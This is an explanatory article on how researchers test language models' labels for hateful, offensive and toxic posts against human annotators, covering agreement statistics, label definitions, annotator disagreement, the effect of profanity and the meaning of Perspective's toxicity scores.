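# Testing whether language models judge offensive and hateful content as people do, and what yes-or-no toxicity labels miss

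## How a model is tested against human labels

Social media platforms and the researchers who study them want to know which posts are hateful or offensive, but there are too many posts for people to read them all. Many now use a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that takes instructions in ordinary language and writes an answer. To test whether a model can do the job, researchers give it posts that people have already labelled and count how often its labels match theirs. Anyone who labels posts, and any model that does so, is called an annotator or rater. Papers often call a model's agreement with human labels "alignment", a word with wider meanings elsewhere in AI research.

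Human labels serve as the standard because, unlike a sum or a piece of code, the offensiveness of a remark can't be checked apart from people's reactions to it.

### The steps of the test

To test a model against human labels, researchers have several people label each post, combine their answers into one label, and compare it with the model's answer to the same question. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* for hostility to immigrants, using 5,000 comments on the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. They recruited six German speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Annotators answered yes or no to whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment with two yeses was labelled "anti-immigrant". All six annotators labelled the same 250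 comments, three labelled each of another 950, and one labelled each of the rest. For the 1,200 comments with several labels, the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct and used it as the standard. They then put the same two questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, copying the annotators' guidelines word for word into the prompt.

Much of the interest in using models to label comments comes from their lower cost. Human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416, while GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28. Using a model also spares people from reading abuse for hours.

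Most posts are harmless, so a random sample would give annotators little to flag. Hakimi and colleagues therefore drew about 40 per cent of their sample from comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged in an earlier pass. This makes better use of the annotators' time, but it also makes hostile comments more common in the test than on the platform, which can strongly affect some scores.

The test is also used outside content moderation. Social scientists run it before they let a model label a whole collection of texts. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), a study of six mechanisms of hostility between groups, scored five models against a sample of posts labelled by two trained annotators, because its later findings would depend on the automated labels. AI developers use the same procedure to check model judges, which grade other models' answers.

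Researchers were testing software against human labels before today's language models existed. Early systems for finding abuse relied on lists of bad words, which ignored context and missed new slang. Trained classifiers, which learn from thousands of human-labelled examples, came next. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, collected human labels for more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments, used a classifier to label 63 million more for personal attacks, and rated it as good as three crowd-workers combined. With ChatGPT, researchers could skip the training examples and ask the model directly. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that it matched trained annotators about 25 percentage points more often than crowd-workers did, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. Their tasks concerned the relevance, topic, stance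 and framing of tweets and news articles, not hatefulness, and they scored accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators agreed, which excluded many of the hard cases. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, did ask about hatefulness. They used 3,481 comments, each labelled by five crowd-workers, and reported that ChatGPT matched the majority answer about 80 per cent of the time. Both studies used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but researchers still follow much the same design.

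### Hard labels and soft labels

Suppose five people read a post, and three call it offensive while two do not. A hard label is a single category for each text, usually the one that most annotators chose, so this post's hard label is "offensive". It is also a binary label, because there are only two options. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each category, in this case 60 per cent offensive and 40 per cent not. If all five people called a second post offensive, it would get the same hard label as the first, so the hard labels would not show that people disagreed about the first post.

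The choice of label changes what counts as a good answer. Suppose one model gives the split post a 90 per cent probability of being offensive and another gives it 60 per cent. Both are right when judged against the hard label, but the second does better against the soft label. Cross-entropy, which grows when a model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose, is 0.98 for the first model and 0.67 for the second, where lower is better.

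Most early studies used hard labels. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, reviewed twelve studies of models as annotators and found that ten assumed one correct label per text. Hard labels can be a practical choice. Li and colleagues declined to treat the votes as probabilities because five crowd-workers are a small sample. One changed vote moves the share by 20 percentage points, and nobody knows how well those five represent the people who would read the comment. Researchers can also score both ways, as Hakimi and colleagues did when they compared classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels. The same kind of classifier scored better whether they used the majority vote or estimates that reflected the annotators' disagreement.

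### One result, several scores

In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, people label 20 as offensive by majority vote. A model flags 30, including 16 of those 20. It has therefore flagged 14 posts that people found acceptable and missed 4 that they found offensive. The people and the model agree that the other 66 are acceptable. Researchers could report any of the following.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Score |
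|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all posts on which model and people match | (16 + 66) / 100 | 0.82 |
| Precision | Share of the model's flags that people share | 16 / 30 | 0.53 |
| Recall | Share of people's offensive posts that the model flags | 16 / 20 | 0.80 |
| F1 | Precision and recall combined; low if either is low | 2 × 0.53 × 0.80 / (0.53 + 0.80) | 0.64 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | (0.82 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) | 0.53 |

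An accuracy of 0.82 is only slightly better than the 0.80 a program would score by never flagging anything, because 80 of the 100 posts are inoffensive. The same problem arises with real data. In the comments that Li and colleagues used, the crowd-workers' majority called 803 of 3,481 toxic, so answering "not toxic" every time would have been right 77 per cent of the time on that question. They therefore reported precision, recall and F1 as well.

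Precision falls when a model flags more inoffensive posts, and recall falls when it misses more offensive ones. A platform that removes posts automatically will worry about precision, since every false flag silences somebody, while one that sends flagged posts to human moderators may care more about recall. When Hakimi and colleagues compared labels on their 5,000 comments, the annotators confirmed only 61 per cent of those GPT-5.2 had flagged, a precision of 0.61. Many papers report "macro-F1", the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts, which can hide a low score on the offensive ones. In the example, the two scores are 0.64 and 0.88, giving a macro-F1 of 0.76.

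Kappa starts from the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. People call 20 per cent of the posts offensive and the model flags 30 per cent. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would say "offensive" on 6 per cent of posts (0.2 × 0.3) and "not offensive" on 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7), and so they would match on 62 per cent. In general, with observed agreement *P*ₒ and chance agreement *P*ₑ,

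κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

The model has covered 20 of the 38 points between chance and perfection, hence 0.53. The program that never flags anything gets exactly 0.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and can be used even when some annotators skipped posts. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In the example it is 0.52. Both statistics can be low when one label is rare, even if the raters mostly agree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts for 14 political science tasks. In four of these, fewer than 14 per cent of the labels were positive. The three gave matching labels on those tasks more than 85 per cent of the time, yet alpha stayed below 0.45. With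 only 100 texts per task, changing a single label could shift alpha considerably.

When people and models give grades instead of categories, their scores can be compared by correlation. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it is unaffected by a constant gap between them. If people rate three posts 1, 2 and 3 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 although they never give a post the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models that graded the factual accuracy of answers. Of the 36 models whose scores correlated with people's at 0.80 or better, only 27 also agreed with individual people at least about as closely as people agreed with each other.

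A paper on the 100 posts could accurately report that its model "reaches 82 per cent accuracy" or that it "shows moderate agreement with human annotators". "Moderate" comes from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". The cut-offs are a convention and do not change with the difficulty of the task.

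Any of these scores could change when the model is used on the platform itself. Suppose it still catches 80 per cent of offensive posts and wrongly flags 17.5 per cent of the others (14 out of 80), but people would call only 2 posts in 100 offensive. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 160 of the 200 offensive ones and 1,715 harmless ones. Accuracy would still be 0.82, but precision would drop to 0.09 and kappa to 0.12.

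### What a person would score

Whether a kappa of 0.53 is good depends on how well a person would have done. When five annotators split three to two on a post, two of them disagree with the hard label. If 70 of the 100 posts drew unanimous votes and 30 split this way, the average annotator would match the hard label on 88 per cent of them. The model's 82 per cent should then be compared with 88 per cent rather than 100. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) object to bare scores mainly because this ceiling differs from task to task, and a score can't be judged good or poor without knowing it.

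Even the figure of 88 slightly overstates how well individual annotators match the majority, because each annotator's own vote counted toward it. A fairer method holds out one annotator, combines the votes of the rest, scores the held-out person against the result, and repeats this for every annotator. The average of these scores is a human baseline, and the model should be scored against the same sets of combined votes.

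The human baseline tends to be low for hateful and offensive posts. In the TikTok study, alpha among the annotators was between 0.43 and 0.49. Annotators for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) sorted posts into hate, offensive and neutral, and reached 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The two trained annotators in the study of intergroup hostility reached 0.64. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), which tested 17 models on hate speech, researchers recruited 55 people to label 100 samples just to estimate how consistent people are. Compared with the scores from the other three studies, 0.53 looks ordinary for a human annotator.

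Comparing a model's score with how well people agree with one another can reverse how the score is read. Nakamura and colleagues divided their 14 tasks into those on which they had agreed with one another fairly well and those on which they had not. In the first group their average alpha was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the second group the same 12 models scored lower, between 0.29 and 0.44, but still agreed with the three researchers more than the researchers had agreed with one another (0.28). This comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they should, because the three had no joint training and never discussed hard cases. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

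The two figures also have to be measured the same way. A majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so almost anyone agrees with it better than with single annotators. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 of their comments. The expert's kappa was 0.73 with the majority but averaged 0.65 with individual annotators, who averaged 0.47 with one another. If a model scored 0.73 with the majority, comparing that with the annotators' 0.47 would make the model look better than it was. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, avoids this problem by checking its model judge against individual people. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and a person, and 0.76 between two people.

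Some researchers have turned the baseline into a formal test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn. Omar and colleagues instead replace one human label per item with the model's and check whether agreement on the panel falls by more than a small margin. On ConvAbuse, a set of abusive conversations with chatbots, agreement (measured by alpha) was 0.72 for the all-human panels. It was 0.73 when the replacement labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.41 when they came from the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. On another dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, none of the 11 models tested passed under the default prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because the margin widens as people disagree more. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once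 human agreement fell below 0.1.

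## Hateful, offensive and toxic are different questions

When a model and an annotator label a post differently, one of them may be wrong, or they may be answering different questions. A football fan who writes "what a fucking goal" is swearing but not attacking anyone, while someone else can call a religious minority less than human in measured prose, without swearing. Dataset creators define "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" differently, so whether either post fits one of those labels depends on the dataset.

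### What the labels mean

Hate speech usually means an attack on people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, analyzed 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots. Almost all of them mention some form of communication, a target and hostile content. Melis and colleagues also require a motive, namely that the hostility stems from characteristics that members of the target's group share. They call the same content offensive language if that motive is absent.

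Definitions of "offensive" share no comparable core. Kim's master's thesis, *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), applies the label to any post that contains profanity or insults but doesn't target a protected characteristic, so even "This is f***ing cool!" counts. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, similarly includes swearing and name-calling in its definition of abusive and offensive language, and its neutral posts contain no "bad language". In a comparison of datasets, *Define Your Terms* (2024) reproduces a definition based on how people might react. Under that definition, a post is offensive if anyone could find it so, and the label covers rudeness, disrespect and toxicity.

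"Profane" means only that a post contains swear words. "Toxic" is much vaguer, and researchers often use it for both hateful and offensive posts. "Harmful" can be wider still. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, uses "harmful content" for everything that researchers call offensive or abusive, including hate speech. Personal attacks, which Wulczyn and colleagues looked for on Wikipedia, are also included, and they need not involve the victim's identity. Taken literally, "harmful" would also require guessing whether a post will have consequences such as violence or discrimination. Melis and colleagues found that only some definitions of hate speech mention consequences.

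### Four hard cases

The table applies these definitions to four invented posts. "Offensive" has two columns because a definition based on swear words and insults gives different answers from one based on disrespect.

| Post | Hateful | Profane | Offensive (swearing or insults) | Offensive (rude or disrespectful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That was fucking brilliant, mate" | No | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
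| "With regret, immigrants are not fully human" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Our referee is a useless idiot" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The government should issue fewer work visas" | No | No | No | Usually not |

Two annotators can each follow a published definition of "offensive" and still give opposite labels. One who takes the word to mean bad language will flag the compliment but not the remark about immigrants, and one who takes it to mean disrespect will do the reverse.

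Insults to individuals are harder to classify than the referee example suggests, because the target may also belong to a protected group. The guidelines for *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (2021) classify a vulgar insult as abusive if it targets one woman and hateful if it targets all women, but they classify an ethnic insult as hateful however many people it targets. Annotators therefore need a different rule for each characteristic, and people working from a one-line definition may not arrive at the same rules.

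In political posts, it is hard to tell criticism of a policy from an attack on the people it affects. Dragomir's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (2026), uses a definition modelled on Meta's rules. The definition covers attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions", which allows criticism of immigration policy. But it also covers calls to exclude people because of a protected characteristic, and many demands about immigration are calls to exclude somebody. The two-question design of Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok study avoids part of this problem, because criticism of a policy alone doesn't count as anti-immigrant.

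### The 2017 split between hate and offence

Many early studies treated offensive posts as hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, set out to separate the two. They randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets containing at least one term from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. Three or more crowd-workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers defined hate speech for the workers as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members, and warned them that no single word, however offensive, was enough to make a tweet hateful.

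A majority of workers agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets, calling 5 per cent of them hate speech and 76 per cent offensive. A filter that treated every term on the list as hate speech would have been wrong about 19 in 20 of these tweets. In many of the offensive tweets, people were quoting rap lyrics or using slurs casually among friends.

Davidson and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels. Its overall F1 was high, at 0.90, because it did well on the offensive tweets, which made up three-quarters of the data. On hate speech, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, meaning it missed almost 40 per cent of the hateful tweets. It tended to choose the milder label when it was wrong.

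The human labels had weaknesses too. Workers tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive, although the definition made no such distinction. The offensive class was also loosely defined. *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018) points out that it included tweets with offensive words but not necessarily an offensive meaning. The 76 per cent figure may therefore reflect how often people swear on Twitter more than how often they insult each other.

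### Turning three classes into two

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used the same three classes for 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network. Three crowd-workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. Agreement between the workers (alpha) was 0.46. The dataset is now a common test for classifiers, but many researchers want a yes-or-no answer, so they have to group the offensive posts with either the hateful or the normal ones.

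| Majority label | Posts | If the question is "toxic?" | If the question is "hateful?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 5,935 | Yes | Yes |
| Offensive | 5,480 | Yes | No |
| Normal | 7,814 | No | No |
| No majority | 919 | Left out | Left out |
| Share of "yes" | | 59% | 31% |

Mathew and colleagues argue for keeping hate and offence apart, yet they merge them as "toxic" when they test classifiers for bias against particular communities. That is reasonable for their purpose, but scores can mislead when a model judges whether posts are hateful and researchers score it on whether they are toxic. Against the "toxic" labels, a model that picked out exactly the 5,935 hateful posts would miss all 5,480 offensive ones, giving an accuracy of 0.72, a recall of 0.52 and a kappa of 0.47. A reader would conclude that the model agreed only moderately with people, even though it matched their judgement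 of hatefulness on every post.

Merging classes also hides disagreement. The 919 posts without a majority each received one vote for hateful, one for offensive and one for normal, and Mathew and colleagues left them out of their analysis. If they had merged two classes before counting votes, each post would have had a two-to-one majority, either for "toxic" (hateful merged with offensive) or for "not hateful" (offensive merged with normal).

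Kim tried both mergers on Davidson and colleagues' tweets with RoBERTa, a language model that researchers train to classify text. Macro-F1 was 0.94 when the model separated hateful and offensive tweets from clean ones, but only 0.70 when it separated hateful tweets from everything else. The second score is lower partly because only 6 per cent of the tweets are hateful, and partly because hateful tweets resemble offensive ones. When Kim trained the model on all three classes, it labelled 49 per cent of the hateful tweets offensive and 43 per cent hateful.

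Kim also tried dropping the offensive class and comparing clear hate with clean posts. A model trained without offensive tweets reached a macro-F1 of 0.93 on a test set that also had none. When Kim put the offensive tweets back and had the model separate hateful tweets from all others, macro-F1 fell to 0.32. The model labelled 81 per cent of the offensive tweets hateful, and only 8 per cent of its hate labels were correct. A test set without borderline posts can therefore make a model look ready for a platform where it would wrongly label thousands of people's posts as hateful.

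### Disputes over HateXplain's labels

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) examined the individual votes behind HateXplain's labels. Among test posts that the majority had called offensive, 67.9 per cent had a dissenting vote, compared with 50.5 per cent of hateful posts and 35.5 per cent of normal ones. On 405 of the 950 disputed test posts (42.6 per cent), annotators had voted only for "hateful" or "offensive", so they agreed that the posts were abusive but not on whether the abuse amounted to hate.

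Muhumuza and colleagues present this as evidence that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between hate and offence. That boundary matters, but the other 545 disputed posts, more than half of the total, had at least one vote for "normal", so annotators disagreed about whether anything was wrong with them at all. Merging hateful and offensive posts into one toxic class would settle only the 405 disputes between those two labels.

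The annotators may have had different thresholds for hate, or some may have read carelessly. HateXplain can be used to check this because its annotators also highlighted the words that justified their label. For the 405 boundary posts, Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of annotators by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. Average overlap was nearly the same for pairs who chose different labels (0.59) and pairs who chose the same one (0.57). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. These results fit different thresholds better than careless reading, although Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three votes per post are too few to rule out noise.

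Some human labels are probably mistakes. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain test posts for which a classifier's output differed from the human label. They judged 335 (56 per cent) problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled "hateful" had no clear target. Because the researchers reviewed only these disagreements, the share of doubtful labels in the whole dataset is likely to be lower.

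Classifiers also do worst on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, an older model of the same type as RoBERTa, on the majority labels. Its accuracy was 80.1 per cent on unanimous posts and 57.9 per cent on disputed ones, a drop of 22 points. Training on soft labels left the gap almost unchanged. The gap grew to 28 points in a version that learned to predict each of 106 annotators' answers separately and then averaged the predictions. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't fix the labels, and that annotators should rate posts on a graded scale instead.

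Much of the 22-point drop would occur with human raters too, because the average annotator matches the majority on only 67 per cent of posts that split annotators two to one, compared with 100 per cent of unanimous ones. The classifier is 9 points below the human figure on disputed posts and 20 points below it on unanimous ones, so its low score on disputed posts reflects disagreement in the labels at least as much as the classifier's own errors.

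### Swear words as a misleading cue

Swear words are common in hateful posts, so a classifier can do fairly well by treating them as a sign of hate. But it will miss hate expressed in clean language. In *THOS* (2023), a set of tweets with separate labels for hate and offence, about 55 per cent of the hateful tweets contained no offensive language.

Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, tested whether language models rely on swearing in this way. They changed only the profanity in sentences from HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that researchers wrote to probe particular weaknesses in hate speech detectors. They replaced the swear word with a blank marker in some sentences and added a stray swear word to the end of others, as in "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve. Fuck."

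Masking the swear words made every system worse at recognising hateful sentences. It also made the systems much better at recognising harmless ones, often close to perfect, which means the swearing had been causing false alarms. Adding a swear word to a harmless sentence sharply lowered accuracy, especially for larger models. Adding one to a hateful sentence made little difference to the language models. Some of the apparent errors on masked hateful sentences may have been correct answers, because the masked word was sometimes a slur and the sentence may no longer have been hateful without it.

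Ye and colleagues also ran the systems on REACT, a multilingual dataset that labels hatefulness and profanity separately. The table shows the share of posts that each system correctly classified as hateful or not, with no worked examples in the prompt. The last row shows how often two human annotators agreed.

| | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, with profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, with profanity |
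|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Human agreement | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Every system in the table recognised more hateful posts when they contained profanity, with gains of 16 to 47 points, while human agreement rose by only 3. The largest gain was for Perspective, a widely used tool built to score toxicity rather than hatefulness. On harmless posts, profanity lowered the systems' accuracy by 5 to 20 points, but it also lowered human agreement by 10, so people find harmless swearing difficult too. These figures are stronger evidence that models miss hateful posts without profanity than that they are unusually prone to flagging harmless swearing.

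Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically for moderation, was the most robust when Ye and colleagues masked or inserted swear words in HateCheck. But on harmless profane posts in REACT it scored 0.77, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 scored 0.92. Specialised training evidently helped with short English test sentences but not with real posts in other languages.

### Writing a definition into the prompt

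If models confuse these labels because the prompt doesn't specify which meaning to use, adding definitions should help. *AfriHate*, for example, uses prompts that define "hate", "abuse" and "neutral" before asking which applies.

Melis and colleagues tested the idea by building definitions of increasing detail from their components and giving them to three models. The effect depended on the model. On HateCheck, Llama 3 had a macro-F1 of 0.85 with no definition and at most 0.80 with one, possibly because it had seen HateCheck in training. Flan-T5, an older Google model, improved from 0.72 to 0.76, and Mistral from 0.79 to 0.82. The definition that each dataset's creators had used didn't give the top score for any model on any of the three datasets, even though it describes what the labels were meant to capture.

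More specific wording reduced some errors but increased others. When the definition of hate speech excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless sentences fell from 35 to 23 per cent, but its error rate on hate with disguised spelling rose from 21 to 29 per cent.

Dragomir found a similar trade-off with seven definitions, among them versions of Meta's and Reddit's rules and an article of the Croatian criminal code. Llama 3's accuracy on HateCheck stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, but the mix of errors changed more. The model wrongly flagged 32 per cent of harmless sentences and missed 6 per cent of hateful ones with the Reddit definition, compared with 47 per cent and 2 per cent with the Croatian one. A platform's users would notice that difference. The Croatian text had the opposite effect on a second model, Qwen 2.5, which became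 more lenient and missed 18 per cent of hateful sentences. A researcher therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a definition will make a model stricter or more lenient.

Dragomir's results by sentence type show that Llama 3 still confused insults to individuals with hate. Across the seven definitions, it correctly labelled 80 to 95 per cent of sentences with harmless profanity as not hateful and caught 81 to 89 per cent of implicit hate, but it recognised only 15 to 45 per cent of insults to individuals as not hateful. Even with the Meta-style definition, which limits hate to attacks based on protected characteristics, it labelled 77 per cent of these insults hateful. The model's labels seem to have depended mostly on whether a sentence was hostile and little on the reason for the hostility, which is what separates hate from offence.

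Dragomir's thesis scores answers under all seven definitions against HateCheck's original labels, so some answers counted as errors may be correct under the definition used. One definition explicitly excludes gender, so a model that followed it would label an attack on women "not hate speech" and be marked wrong. Qwen's many misses under the Croatian article could have a similar explanation, since the article covers incitement to violence or hatred and a contemptuous remark may fall short of that. Researchers would have to relabel the sentences under each definition to measure how well a model applies it.

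Differences in definition don't explain every error. Llama 3 misclassified 355 of the 3,728 sentences under all seven definitions, and Qwen misclassified 228. For both models, more than half of these sentences quoted or mentioned hateful language to condemn it. All the models in the two studies were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and none is newer than 2024, so today's strongest models may well follow a written definition more closely.

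## What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Annotators can share a definition, apply it correctly and still mean different things by "no", but the dataset will record the same answer for all of them. Suppose three annotators say that the comment "You people never learn" is not offensive. One may see nothing wrong with it. Another may find it rude, but not rude enough to count as offensive. The third may think it depends on who "you people" are, consider both answers defensible, and pick "no" because the form allows only one.

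A binary label combines the severity of the text, the rater's threshold (how severe a text must be before that rater flags it) and whether the rater found both answers reasonable. When a model's label differs from a person's, the model is clearly mistaken only if it misjudged how severe the post is. It may instead rate the severity as the person does but flag posts at a lower threshold, or it may have been as uncertain between the two answers as the person was and given the other one.

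### Same ranking, different thresholds

Suppose Ana and Ben read five invented comments and give them the same severity ranking, shown below. Ana flags the top three as offensive. Ben is harder to offend and flags only the top one. Carla ranks the comments differently because she finds condescension worse than a plain insult.

| Comment, most severe first (Ana and Ben) | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
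| "You're subhuman filth" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You're a worthless moron" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You're an idiot" | Yes | No | No |
| "Aw, at least you tried" | No | No | Yes |
| "I think you're mistaken" | No | No | No |

Ana and Ben rank the comments identically, a correlation of 1, yet their labels match on only three of the five, a raw agreement of 60 per cent. Ana flags 60 per cent of the comments and Ben 20 per cent, so by chance they would match on 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44 of them. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.29. This is the highest kappa possible when one rater flags three of the five comments and the other flags one. Their labels differ only because their thresholds do, but a reader who saw only the kappa would think that they had quite different views.

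Ana's labels also match Carla's on 60 per cent of the comments, with a kappa of 0.17. The two women disagree about whether "You're an idiot" is worse than "Aw, at least you tried". Their thresholds don't explain the mismatch, since each flags three comments. Raw agreement is the same for the other pair, even though those two differ only in how bad a comment must be before they flag it.

The direction of the disagreements is a weak clue to their cause. Whenever Ana and Ben differ, Ana says "yes", as one would expect if she simply has a lower threshold. Ana and Carla differ once in each direction. But Ben would have given the same labels if he had agreed with Ana about the worst comment and ranked the other four differently.

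The distinction matters for improving a model. If a model behaves like Ana and the platform's annotators like Ben, developers can have it score comments and raise the cut-off until it flags only the worst one. If it behaves like Carla and the annotators like Ana, no cut-off will reproduce their labels. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 flagged many comments that the annotators didn't. It may have ranked the comments much as they did but had a lower threshold, or it may have misread many of them. We can't tell which from precision alone. Some effects of changing a definition, as in Dragomir's tests of Llama 3, also look like shifts in threshold.

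People's thresholds seem to differ. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. People who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic, and so were members of groups that have historically faced harassment, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults. Because the comments were random, these groups probably weren't reading worse ones. A lower threshold is the simplest explanation, but some of them may also rank comments differently, for instance because they recognise slurs that other people miss. Researchers need several ratings from the same person to estimate that person's threshold.

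### A share of votes is not a severity score

It is tempting to read a soft label as a measure of severity, with 90 per cent as "very toxic" and 30 per cent as "slightly toxic". This works up to a point if everyone ranks texts in the same order. A rater then flags a text whenever its severity reaches that rater's threshold, so

share of "yes" votes = share of raters whose threshold is at or below the text's severity.

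Under this rule, a more severe text never gets fewer votes than a milder one, but it may get the same number. Ana and Ben alone would give the five comments soft labels of 100, 50, 50, 0 and 0 per cent, which reduces five levels of severity to three. A larger group with more varied thresholds would separate the comments in the middle, but once a text crosses everyone's threshold, its label stays at 100 per cent no matter how severe it is.

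If raters disagree about severity, the soft label can even reverse the order. Suppose ten people rate two comments from 0 to 100, and all of them flag anything rated 25 or more. Everyone rates the first comment, a mild sneer, 30. The second contains a coded slur. Six people recognise the slur and rate the comment 95, while four take it for an innocent phrase and rate the comment 10.

| | Ratings | Average severity | Share who flag it |
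|---|---|---|---|
| Mild sneer | Ten people: 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Coded slur | Six people: 95; four people: 10 | 61 | 60% |

The sneer has the higher soft label although its average severity is half that of the slur. Nobody's threshold differs in this example.

The toxicity scores in Civil Comments, a widely used dataset of readers' comments from news websites, are shares of this kind. A score of 0.6 means that 60 per cent of a comment's annotators called it toxic, so a mild remark that all of them call toxic can score higher than a vicious one that only some do. If a researcher asks a model to rate how toxic each comment is from 0 to 1 and checks its answers against these scores, the comparison is between severity and the share of annotators who called the comment toxic. A model that rated the sneer 0.30 and the slur 0.95 would miss the two scores by 0.70 and 0.35, even though it had judged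 both comments exactly as the people who understood them did.

### What a Perspective score meant

Perspective, the tool that missed most of the hateful posts without profanity in Ye and colleagues' tests, returned a score of the same type. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released it in 2017 as a free service that other companies' software could use. By 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. The service's homepage, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The score is the estimated likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. If "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, Perspective predicts that about eight readers in ten would call it toxic, so the score is a model's estimate of a soft label.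 It doesn't measure how toxic those readers would find the comment.

Perspective also scored other attributes, and its homepage lists "severe toxicity", insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. The severe toxicity score helped users who wanted to find only the worst comments. But Perspective calculated every score as a probability, so this one estimated how many readers would call a comment severely toxic, not how toxic the comment was.

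When MIT Technology Review tested the original 2017 version of Perspective, "Trump sucks" scored 96 per cent and "The Holocaust never happened" scored 21 per cent. The definition of toxicity may explain some of that gap, because it is largely about rudeness and Holocaust denial can be phrased politely. But some of the gap was plain error. The model also scored "Jews are human" at 72 per cent and "Jews are not human" at 64 per cent, and a group of readers would be very unlikely to vote that way. A low score from Perspective could therefore mean that few readers would object, or that the model had failed to predict their objections.

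Websites had to turn the scores into decisions. Coral, which makes commenting software for news organisations, let publishers set a "toxicity threshold" for Perspective's score, with a default of 80 per cent. This is a cut-off on the share of people expected to object, unlike a rater's threshold. If Perspective had predicted the votes in the example above perfectly, Coral's default would have flagged the mild sneer but not the coded slur.

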